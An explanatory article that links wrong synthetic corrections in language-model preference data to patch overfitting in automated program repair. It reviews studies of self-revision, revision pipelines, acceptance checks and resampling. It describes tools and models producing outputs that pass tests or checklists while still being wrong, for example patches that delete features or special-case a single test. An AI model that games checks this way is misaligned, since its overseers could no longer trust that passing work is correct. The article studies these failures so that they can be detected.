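# When synthetic corrections are wrong: patch overfitting and the quality of preference data

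## Corrected responses, program patches and the problem they share

Developers of language models use preference data to steer a model towards better answers. This data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, where the one labelled better is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. In many recent datasets, a model writes the chosen response by correcting a flawed answer, and some of these corrections are wrong in ways that the developer's checks miss. Researchers in automated program repair, the branch of software engineering that tries to fix bugs without a programmer, have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. Their tools write patches that pass every available test but leave the program broken, which the researchers call patch overfitting.

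### How preference pairs train a model

The labels come from people or from another model, and the machine-labelled sets can be much larger. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines four open datasets. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and GPT-4o the 270,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture, while people judged 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 and 22,000 in HelpSteer3. The label is a comparison because comparing two responses is easier than scoring one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still confidently pick the more accurate of two.

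Developers use the pairs in two ways. One is to train a reward model, a separate model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Training adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The developer then has the language model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and trains the language model to produce responses like the high-scoring ones more often.

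Direct preference training adjusts the language model itself, without using a scorer. It aims to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before training. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that different outcomes can satisfy this aim. The chosen response's probability can rise while the rejected one's falls, both can rise with the chosen one's rising more, or both can fall with the chosen one's falling less.

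### Why models write the better response

The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for this kind of training. The researchers, working at the AI company Anthropic, wanted a harmless assistant without collecting human labels of harm. They started from a model that tried to help with anything. In their example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then instructed to list what is harmful or illegal in its answer, and it raises privacy and the law. Instructed to rewrite the answer, it advises against the break-in. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite with principles drawn at random from a list of sixteen, collecting four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, about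 three quarters of which were also written by a model.

Bai and colleagues used these revisions as examples to imitate in ordinary fine-tuning, not as chosen responses in preference pairs. They built the pairs separately by having the fine-tuned model write two responses to a prompt and a model pick the less harmful one. Later developers combined the two steps.

Bai and colleagues used a model partly for practical reasons. Training on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of labels, and changing the objective meant collecting new ones. They also expected AI systems to become too capable for people to supervise unaided. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although its revisions were generally more harmless than the original responses. When the researchers scored successive revisions with preference models trained on human labels, harmlessness, which the revisions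 were meant to improve, rose with each round while helpfulness fell.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use revised answers directly in preference pairs. A small model answers a prompt, and a stronger model (the reviser) improves the answer with as few changes as it can. The original becomes the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. In one published case, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The original answer gives the number in Paris as two in one sentence and three in the next; the revision corrects the first number and keeps the outline. The argument for light revision is that it leaves fewer differences between the responses, because two independently written answers differ in dozens of ways, most of them irrelevant, and training can't isolate the one that determined the label.

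Correction pairs are still in use. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (October 2026) starts from prompts whose requirements a validator can check one at a time. It samples several responses from a student model and focuses on near misses, especially those that meet at least half but not all of the requirements. The student corrects its own near miss with hints from a teacher model, and the two versions form a pair once they pass validation.

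Other pipelines have a stronger model write the chosen response. For the open Portuguese models of *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen side of about 28,000 pairs under a written constitution. One reason to build pairs in advance, according to *Thomson* (2026), is that the stronger model can see a subject expert's marking rubric while it writes, which would be impractical during training. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model both refines answers and judges the refinements for more than 78,000 queries, without human involvement. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions, both responses in line with the constitution and rankings of possible responses.

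### Program repair: plausible and correct

A repair tool takes a buggy program and a test suite. Each test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the expected one. At least one test fails, which exposes the bug, and the passing tests cover behaviour that the repair should preserve. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the tool locates suspicious code, generates candidate changes to it, and runs the tests on every candidate, discarding those that fail.

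A patch that passes the tests is called plausible. It is correct only if it does what the task requires, including in cases that no test covers. An overfitting patch is plausible but incorrect.

A small invented example shows the gap. The function below should report whether a year is a leap year.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose the suite has three tests: 2023 should give False, 2024 True and 1900 False. The last one fails, since 1900 divides by four but was not a leap year. A tool might return this patch:

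```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

All three tests now pass, but the function is still wrong about 2100. Any programmer would spot the trick. A less obvious patch changes the last line to `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. This passes the same tests, gets 2100 right, and looks like a proper rule. But century years divisible by 400 are leap years, so the patch gets 2000 wrong, which the buggy original got right.

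Suppose a model is asked about the first ascent of Everest and answers that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit on 29 May 1963. A reviewer flags the year. The reviser correctly changes it to 1953, but adds a sentence saying that the two men climbed from the Tibetan side, along the North Ridge, when they actually climbed from Nepal, by the South Col. If only the flagged sentence is checked, the correction passes despite the new error, just as the patch that breaks 2000 passes the three tests, none of which covers that case.

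Judging correctness requires an oracle, the source of the expected result. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that the oracle can be an assertion in a test, a reference implementation or a reviewer's judgement. They add that running more tests does not verify the expected results written into them. Repair researchers often use the developer's own fix as the standard. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count a patch as correct if it behaves the same way as that fix. Requiring the same text would be too strict, since 45 of the 177 correct patches in a study cited by Wu and colleagues differed syntactically from the developer's.

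### What two studies found in 2015

For some years, repair researchers measured success by counting the bugs for which their tool found a patch that passed the tests. The best-known tool, GenProg, randomly deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, then builds further candidates from those that pass more tests. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

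Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the archived patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They reran the tests, this time comparing the programs' actual outputs with the correct ones, and then analysed each patch that passed.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs with a correct patch |
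|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Some 304 of GenProg's 414 patches did not produce the right output even on the tests that had supposedly accepted them. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means it finished without an error, and did not check the image it produced. The patched PHP interpreter ran the script that tested it, so a crash could count as a pass.

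The patches that passed were mostly wrong because they removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so deleting the feature made the failure go away. In libtiff, a safety check against integer overflow fired when it should not have, and no test depended on its firing when it should. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code. To illustrate the problem, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three bugs, as many as AE and one more than GenProg.

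Qi and colleagues also ran GenProg with repaired test scripts and extra tests that exposed the known bad patches. It produced 13 new patches, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Either the correct repairs lay outside the changes GenProg could make or its search could not reach them, and no test suite can fix either problem. A stricter check on synthetic corrections would probably have a similar effect, in that a dataset builder would keep fewer wrong corrections but would not get better ones. Qi and colleagues presented the study as the most-influential-paper talk at ISSTA, a conference on software testing, in June 2025.

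Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), asked how much patches overfit when the tests run properly. They needed two independent test suites for each program, one to guide the repair and one to judge it. The second suite is a held-out check, meaning that its content and results play no part in producing or selecting the patch. Large programs rarely come with two good suites, so the team used homework from an introductory C course, 998 buggy versions of six small programs. For each program, the instructor had written one suite from the assignment's requirements, and a program-analysis tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution.

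With the instructor's tests as the guide, GenProg found a patch for about 60 per cent of the buggy programs it tried. The median patch passed all of the guiding tests, by definition, and 75.0 per cent of the held-out ones (the mean was 68.7). TrpAutoRepair, which is RSRepair under an earlier name, had the same median. Each suite held only six to ten tests, so this is roughly two failures per patch, and on student exercises; the percentage itself should not travel. Some of the patterns are more useful:

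- Guiding suites with better coverage gave better patches.
- Programs that already passed most of their tests were more likely to lose working behaviour under repair than to gain it.
- Patches made with the instructor's tests did well on the generated tests, while patches made with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's.

The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their submissions passed, and the repair tools did no worse than the students on the held-out suite. So having a human author doesn't guarantee that a program will avoid overfitting, at least when the author is a beginner working towards a score.

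Later work often uses two benchmarks, Defects4J and SWE-bench. Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, each with the developer's fix and a test suite. It became a common benchmark for Java repair, so Zhang and colleagues could collect 2,274 labelled plausible patches for it from more than 30 tools. SWE-bench gives a system an issue description and a snapshot of the whole code repository, then runs tests associated with the task on the system's patch. Coding agents on such tasks often run tests and revise their patch several times before submitting it, so Wu and colleagues want evaluators to record which tests influenced the patch and which were run afterwards.

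### How far the comparison holds

Neither of the 2015 studies involved preference data. Carrying their results over is an inference from the shared structure, which looks like this:

| Program repair | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Bug | The flaw in the rejected response |
| Patch | The correction, offered as the chosen response |
| Test suite | The acceptance check: a reference answer, a rubric, a judge model or a reward model |
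| Developer's fix | A response that a knowledgeable person wrote or corrected, where one exists |
| Reviewer | The annotator who decides whether the correction is right |

The analogy is weakest at the test suite, because prose rarely has an executable specification. A test covers few cases, but it settles the ones it covers, such as whether the function returned True for 1900. When Qi and colleagues judged a plausible patch incorrect, they could write a new test that exposed the fault, and anyone could rerun it. To check the sentence about the North Ridge, someone has to look up the route or use a judge model that may make the same mistake as the reviser. A check on prose can therefore accept a wrong sentence or reject a correct one. Code, arithmetic with a known answer, and the itemised requirements of *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* are closer to program repair, so findings from program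 repair should apply best to them.

Most prompts also have no equivalent of the developer's fix. In program repair, nearly every benchmark bug has such a fix. But in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) warn against treating it as perfect ground truth, after finding analysts who disagreed about the same patch even though they could see the fix.

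The other difference is in what the label means. A repair tool presents its patch as a fix for the bug. A preference pair only ranks one response above the other, so the ranking can be right even when the correction is wrong. Suppose the original Everest answer had also named the wrong climbers, and the reviser had corrected the names and the year but invented the route. The chosen response would contain a falsehood, but the label would still be correct. In the earlier version of the example, the reviser replaced one error with another, and it is hard to say which answer is better.

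Even when a preference pair is ranked correctly, the chosen response may not be a good one to learn from. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the chosen responses merit about eight out of ten and the rejected ones six. A model whose own responses already merit nine may get worse if training makes the eights more likely. The example reflects a real case, since about 80 per cent of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than the one they were training.

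## Producing corrections and counting what they change

A dataset builder can get a correction from a stronger model, from the model that wrote the flawed answer, or from that same model with a hint from a stronger one. Often nobody compares the correction with the original before labelling it as better, and the label is right only if the revision improved the answer.

### Who writes the correction

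D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced the stronger-model method as CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). They sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had GPT-4 Turbo revise them. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher improving a student's work, make the answer "clearer, more correct, and more engaging", copy whatever needed no correction, and give no sign that the text was a revision. They then discarded outputs that broke the required format or changed the length too much. This left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts, but neither filter tests whether a revision is correct.

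The revisions stay closer to the originals than fresh answers do, but they still change a lot of text. On average, an original and its revision shared 43 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) found in either, compared with 24 per cent when GPT-4 Turbo answered the prompt from scratch. Turning an original into its revision still took about 1,100 single-character edits.

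The restaurant example from the previous section shows that a correction can also add an unsupported claim. The user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is, going by the table. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the count and rightly added that the Paris restaurants make up 60 per cent of the list. It then wrote that the restaurants reflect Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The table lists only names, cities and countries, so it doesn't support that remark, even if many people would agree with it. GPT-4 Turbo may have been following the instruction to be engaging. Because one label covers the whole response, training on the pair favours the remark along with the corrected count.

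Narrower instructions may help. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write four revisions of each weak tutor reply, each improving one aspect: identifying the student's mistake, giving step-by-step hints, addressing the core misunderstanding, or being clear. A fifth revision improved all four. The researchers labelled every revision as better than its original, then had two annotators examine samples of about 126 pairs each. The annotators agreed with 97 and 92 per cent of the labels.

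Those figures are good, but the samples also included pairs made by having the model spoil a good reply. Making a reply worse is probably easier than improving it, so agreement on the improvements alone may be lower. Labelling pairs by how they were made also had an advantage over asking a model to judge them. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose between existing replies, it matched people's preferences on at most 66 per cent of pairs, though many of those pairs were close calls.

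In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student rewrites its own near misses, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher. Each hint lists the requirements the answer missed, the changes it needs and the content worth keeping. A rewrite passes validation if it is not degenerate and meets every requirement the validator can check. In the main run, 6,000 sampled responses included 2,428 near misses, which yielded 1,443 accepted corrections. About four in ten near misses therefore produced no usable correction, even with a hint.

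A prompt in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* shows a limit of this check. The user asks which country has the world's largest clock and wants an answer in Ukrainian that starts with the word "grandfather" and includes the keyword "emotion" and a postscript. The student first wrote about Russia, the world's largest country. The accepted correction names Saudi Arabia, because of the clock in Mecca. But an answer that named the wrong country could also meet the requirements on language, opening word, keyword and postscript.

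The pipeline also builds reverse pairs, in which the teacher writes a new prompt that the failed answer does satisfy (here, a question about the largest country) and the failed answer becomes the chosen response. A teacher model must confirm that the failed answer is truthful before the pipeline accepts a reverse pair, but the pipeline does not require this check for corrections. A blind human audit covered only the reverse pairs, and the majority of annotators agreed with 99 per cent of the labels.

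### Right and wrong, before and after

Self-revision needs no stronger model, and researchers have more detailed counts for it than for any other method. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sorts revisions by whether the answer was correct before and after. A helpful flip changes a wrong answer to a right one, and a harmful flip changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Two rates follow. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. Harmful flips can come only from the right answers and helpful flips only from the wrong ones, so the change in accuracy is:

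net change = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Zhang had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. The questions came from three benchmarks: BoolQ, with 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages; GSM8K, with 1,319 school arithmetic problems; and Corr2Cause, with 2,246 questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Not every model has a result on every benchmark, which leaves 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

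Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 cases: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B rose from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4 to 30.5 per cent on BoolQ. Zhang marks an answer wrong if the scoring program cannot read it, so part of a drop that large may be due to formatting.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. In a separate test on BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions while holding their first answers fixed. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral request to double-check. As the instructions pushed models more forcefully to switch, harmful flips increased more than helpful ones. This is awkward for dataset builders, who usually write instructions assuming that the answer needs improving.

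A small net change can hide many more changes to individual answers. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 1,220 right answers before revision and 1,216 after it, but it had corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both times because none of its answers flipped. Its instructions let it keep the old answer, and the scoring treated that as the default.

### The same counts as preference pairs

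Zhang studied what happens when a system revises its answers before showing them to a user, and did not build a dataset. If someone building one had labelled each of these revisions as the chosen response, the published counts would map directly onto four kinds of preference pair. The regrouping below is not Zhang's.

| Original | Correction | Kind of pair | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ |
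|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Rightly ordered | 381 | 122 |
| Right | Wrong | Inverted | 44 | 159 |
| Right | Right | Tied, both right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Tied, both wrong | 708 | 227 |
| | | Total | 1,319 | 3,270 |

Revision raises the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 points, but the results are less impressive as preference data. Of the 1,319 pairs, only 381 have a right answer ranked above a wrong one, and 44 have the reverse. In the other 894, both final answers are right or both are wrong. The chosen response ends in a wrong answer in 752 pairs, or 57 per cent.

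A tied pair may still be useful, because one explanation may be clearer than the other, or one wrong answer may contain fewer mistakes. But the label then records a difference in something other than the final answer, and nobody has checked that this difference favours the revision.

The larger model's set looks much better overall, with only 386 wrong chosen responses (12 per cent), but 159 of the 281 pairs where the answer changed (57 per cent) are inverted. A builder might reasonably drop every pair whose final answer stayed the same, because a model would learn little from them. On yes-or-no questions, that would remove nearly all the ties and leave a dataset with more wrong labels than right ones.

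The other models with published counts did better. Inverted pairs made up 29 per cent of the changed answers for Olmo-3.1-32B on BoolQ, 25 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on GSM8K, and 14 and 19 per cent for two reasoning models on Corr2Cause.

These numbers describe particular runs and should not serve as general error rates. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4 per cent on GSM8K, which is very low for school arithmetic, and several much larger models in the study also started below 40. The way the study collected and scored first answers probably lowered these starting scores, in which case an easy second chance would inflate the recoveries. Even if we accept the run as it stands, Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate is imprecise, as Zhang gives a 95 per cent interval of 14.2 to 24.3 per cent.

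### Why a better starting model can give more inverted pairs

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, 35.0 per cent, but the larger one had a far lower harm rate, 5.4 per cent against 19.1. The larger model still produced more inverted pairs than correctly ordered ones, because its harm rate applied to 2,921 initially right answers (89.3 per cent of the total) and its recovery rate to only 349 wrong ones.

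The effect is easier to see with the larger model's rates held fixed while the starting accuracy varies. For every 1,000 prompts:

| Starting accuracy | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Inverted share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 175 | 27 | 13% |
| 80% | 70 | 43 | 38% |
| 90% | 35 | 49 | 58% |
| 95% | 18 | 51 | 75% |

At these rates, harmful flips outnumber helpful ones when starting accuracy exceeds about 86.5 per cent. In general, the threshold is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

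In practice, harm and recovery rates change as models improve, and a model that revises carefully can avoid the problem. Olmo-3.1-32B started at 85.8 per cent on BoolQ and changed only 1.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, so its helpful flips outnumbered its harmful ones by 96 to 40. But the more accurate a model is at the start, the lower its harm rate has to be. If a model starts at 95 per cent and recovers 35 per cent of its errors, the harm rate has to stay below about 1.8 per cent just to keep inverted pairs in the minority.

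The same arithmetic applies when a stronger model does the revising, as in CLAIR. A stronger reviser should correct more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones, but neither rate can be inferred from its general ability. Whoever builds the dataset has to measure both on a sample with known answers, which open-ended prompts rarely have.

### Why revisions go wrong

A reviser has to notice what is wrong and then produce something better. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two abilities. It used 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities, each with a checklist averaging about ten yes-or-no items. A response passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every item. The 34 models tested had up to five turns to produce a passing response.

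The models' performance barely changed when they tried to improve their answers on their own. Most of the larger models improved greatly when the researchers told them which items they had failed.

| Model | First answer | Turn 5, alone | Turn 5, told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
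| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

In another test, the researchers supplied the complete checklist as criteria, without explaining how to meet them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4.7 to 48.2 per cent. When models received feedback on half the items, they fixed those and made little progress on the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can often make a repair but don't know which one to make.

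These scores warrant some caution because the same checklist was used for both feedback and scoring. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem with program patches by using separate test suites. A response that meets all ten items after five rounds of feedback is plausible, but it might still contain a new error that no item covers. The items can also give away part of the answer, since the researchers had models write most of the checklists from reference answers. For example, a student who reads "mentions that the contract lacked consideration" does not have to notice that consideration was missing.

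Repeated attempts also made answers worse. Between its second and third turns, DeepSeek-R1 went from correct to incorrect in 19.1 per cent of cases and from incorrect to correct in only 8.1 per cent. Its reasoning became much shorter after the first turn and mostly confirmed that the earlier answer was coherent.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared how well crowdworkers and five models revised their own answers, giving both groups the same instructions for the first answer and the revision. In one task, MalAlgoQA, participants and models had to choose which of four lines of reasoning led to a given answer to a maths question. The crowdworkers' average score rose from 83.0 to 88.0 per cent after revision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 82.9 to 81.5 per cent, and none of the models gained more than half a point.

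In another task, participants read a film review and guessed the rating out of ten. Revising their guesses made all five models less accurate and the people more accurate. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because their first guesses were less accurate than every model's and left more room for improvement.

To test whether the models were using their first answers when they revised, Tao and colleagues also had them answer again from scratch, repeating each comparison ten times. Revision did significantly worse than a fresh attempt in six of the 15 combinations of model and task and significantly better in one. The other eight showed no clear difference. When a model revises its own answer, the result often amounts to another attempt at the same question.

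The next experiment by Tao and colleagues complicates the conclusion of Lee and colleagues. On MalAlgoQA, models changed their wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could partly distinguish the two, but this didn't lead to better answers. Tao and colleagues then told each model only whether its answer was right or wrong. With three options left, random guessing would correct a third of the wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 41 per cent. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large corrected only 17 per cent.

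The two studies differ in how much information they give the reviser. A checklist item describes what is missing, while "your answer is incorrect" only rules out one option. Many of the gains in *REFINEBENCH* probably came from the description, not just from knowing that something was wrong. For a builder, this favours hints that spell out the fault, like those in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, over a bare request to try again.

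Tao and colleagues also had models revise each other's answers. On MalAlgoQA, only the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, improved answers from a broad range of sources, and it helped most where the source was much weaker. They suggest that a model pulls an answer towards what it would normally have written itself, which helps if its normal answer is better and hurts otherwise. If so, CLAIR's pairing of a small model with a much stronger reviser is sensible, but the advantage should shrink as the small model catches up.

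Part of the damage comes from the instructions. Tao and colleagues asked participants to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which encourages disagreement. When they told models to revise film ratings only after finding a specific error, the models revised far less often and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. Newer models may also be better at finding their own faults, but the accuracy of GPT-5.2, the newest in the study, still fell from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent on MalAlgoQA.

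### Whether to revise at all

If revision can do harm, a builder might revise only some answers. Zhang tested this with a gate, a small classifier that determines from the first answer whether to request a revision. It uses signals such as the probability the model assigned to its own words and whether the answer was in the expected format.

The gate worked very well in some cases but removed the benefit of revision in others. Revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising selectively with the gate raised it to 86.0. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B gained more than 27 points on Corr2Cause from revising everything, but nothing with the gate. Zhang also chose one of three policies for each model and task (always revise, never revise, or use the gate), and accuracy still fell in 10 of the 82 cases. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it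 cannot be confirmed from the surviving records that the gate was tuned and tested on separate examples in every case.

A gate that raises accuracy can still admit many inverted pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the gate let through 276 helpful flips and 106 harmful ones, so 28 per cent of the changed answers would carry the wrong label. Zhang's formula for the value of a gate includes a weight for how much worse a harmful flip is than a missed recovery, but the experiments count them equally. Equal weights are hard to justify in a preference dataset, because keeping a harmful revision trains the model towards the wrong answer, while skipping a helpful one leaves the dataset one pair smaller.

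A dataset builder can also write the revision first, compare it with the original, and then decide whether to discard it. This suits datasets better than live systems, where the gate has to run before the revision is written because it is partly meant to save the work of writing one.

With reference answers, the builder can go further and revise only the answers known to be wrong, so that no final answer can flip from right to wrong. But Tao and colleagues measured recovery rates of only 17 to 41 per cent, so most of the corrections would still be wrong, and the builder would have to check them against the reference too. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* applies both filters, so every accepted correction is a helpful flip by the prompt's checkable requirements. An inverted pair can arise only if the student makes the answer worse in a way the validator does not check, such as by replacing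 a true statement with a false one.

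## What a passed check shows, and how retrying weakens it

Few dataset builders can read every correction, so most use an acceptance check to choose which ones to keep. How strongly a pass suggests that a correction is good depends on how often the check makes mistakes, how good the corrections were before the check, and how many attempts the reviser had.

### How many accepted corrections are correct

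Let q be the share of corrections that are correct before checking. The check has a false-accept rate f, the share of wrong corrections that pass, and a false-reject rate g, the share of correct ones that fail. The corrections that pass then consist of q(1 − g) correct ones and (1 − q)f wrong ones, so:

share of accepted corrections that are correct = q(1 − g) / (q(1 − g) + (1 − q)f)

Suppose f is 0.3 and g is 0.1. If 40 per cent of the corrections are correct before the check, 67 per cent of the accepted ones will be correct. If only 10 per cent are correct before the check, that figure drops to 25 per cent, so most accepted corrections are wrong even though the check itself is the same. The pass rate falls only from 54 to 36 per cent, so it does little to reveal the change.

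This matters to anyone who tests a check on easy prompts and then uses it on hard ones. If the builder wants 90 per cent of accepted corrections to be correct, and g is still 0.1, the check can pass at most about 7 per cent of wrong corrections when q is 0.4, but only about 1 per cent when q is 0.1.

False rejects have less effect on this share. Removing them in the harder case raises it only from 25 to 27 per cent. Their main harm is that they discard good corrections, sometimes most of them. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for model-written tests, in which such tests filtered proposed fixes. Of the fixes that passed, 47.8 per cent were right by the benchmark's standard, but the filter had discarded four fifths of the right ones.

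False rejects can also produce wrong labels if the builder uses failed attempts as rejected responses. With the same f and g and a q of 0.8, 36 per cent of the failed corrections are correct. Pairing one of them with a wrong correction that passed inverts the preference label.

### Retrying until a correction passes

When a correction fails the check, the obvious next step is to have the reviser try again. Suppose a dataset has 100 easy prompts, on which each attempt is correct 80 per cent of the time, and 100 hard prompts, on which each attempt is correct 5 per cent of the time. The check passes every correct correction and 20 per cent of wrong ones. The builder keeps the first correction that passes.

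| Attempts allowed | Accepted, easy prompts | Accepted, hard prompts | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 24 | 85 | 23 | 79% |
| 3 | 100 | 56 | 107 | 49 | 68% |
| 10 | 100 | 94 | 115 | 79 | 59% |

About 95 per cent of accepted corrections are correct on easy prompts and about 21 per cent on hard ones, however many attempts the builder allows. Retrying still lowers the overall share that are correct, because most easy prompts pass at the first attempt and the later attempts go mainly to hard ones. The nine extra attempts add about 86 accepted corrections, of which 56 are wrong.

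Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. Let a be the probability that one attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. With up to N independent attempts at a prompt, the probability of ending up with a correct accepted answer is:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the accepted-share formula applied to a single prompt. It doesn't depend on N, so more attempts can't raise the result above a/s.

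A stricter check helps more than extra attempts do. If the check in the example passed 2 per cent of wrong corrections instead of 20, ten attempts would give a dataset that was 90 per cent correct. It would also contain about 137 correct corrections instead of 115, because accepting a wrong correction ends the search before a correct one can be found.

### What happened when repair tools searched more widely

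Repair researchers found the same effect when they tried to make their tools more capable. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs in eight large open-source applications. Both tools search a long list of possible patches for the first that passes the tests. SPR orders the list by hand-written rules, and Prophet by a statistical model of programmers' past fixes.

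Correct patches were rare. For 45 of the bugs, the search space contained none at any setting, and no bug had more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. The exception was the PHP interpreter, where the ratio was tens to one. It had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other application.

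Long and Rinard then widened the search from 200 places in the program to 2,000, and allowed more kinds of change at each place. These are Prophet's results for the bugs that had a correct patch somewhere in the search:

| Search | Bugs with a correct patch in reach | Correct patch came first | Wrong patch came first | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other applications, narrow | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
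| Other applications, widest | 11 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| PHP, narrow | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| PHP, widest | 13 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Outside PHP, the wider search space included correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet found correct patches for three fewer. In seven cases, a wrong patch passed the tests first and blocked the correct one. PHP's stronger tests kept the number of patches blocked this way nearly constant, and most of the loss there came from the 12-hour time limit.

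A builder who samples more corrections for each prompt faces a similar trade-off, though probably at milder ratios, since a language model doesn't try edits mechanically. The search order also mattered. In the narrow search outside PHP, with the same patches and the same tests, SPR put a correct patch first for two bugs and Prophet for five. Prophet did better because it also used information the tests don't provide, about what programmers' fixes usually look like.

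### Resampling with language models

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short Python functions for the HumanEval benchmark, with at least 200 attempts per task. They checked each solution with the benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran those that passed through a much larger test suite.

The share of wrong solutions among those that passed rose with the number of attempts because, as in the invented example, the models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained. Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong solution. When the penalty for accepting a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the attempts carried no penalty. Nobody knows the right ratio for a preference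 dataset, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Solutions that passed the tests were also less likely to be correct when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, a solution that passed the ordinary tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. This favours using a better reviser over making more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues expect the same limit to affect training data that developers collect by resampling, but they did not train a model to test this.

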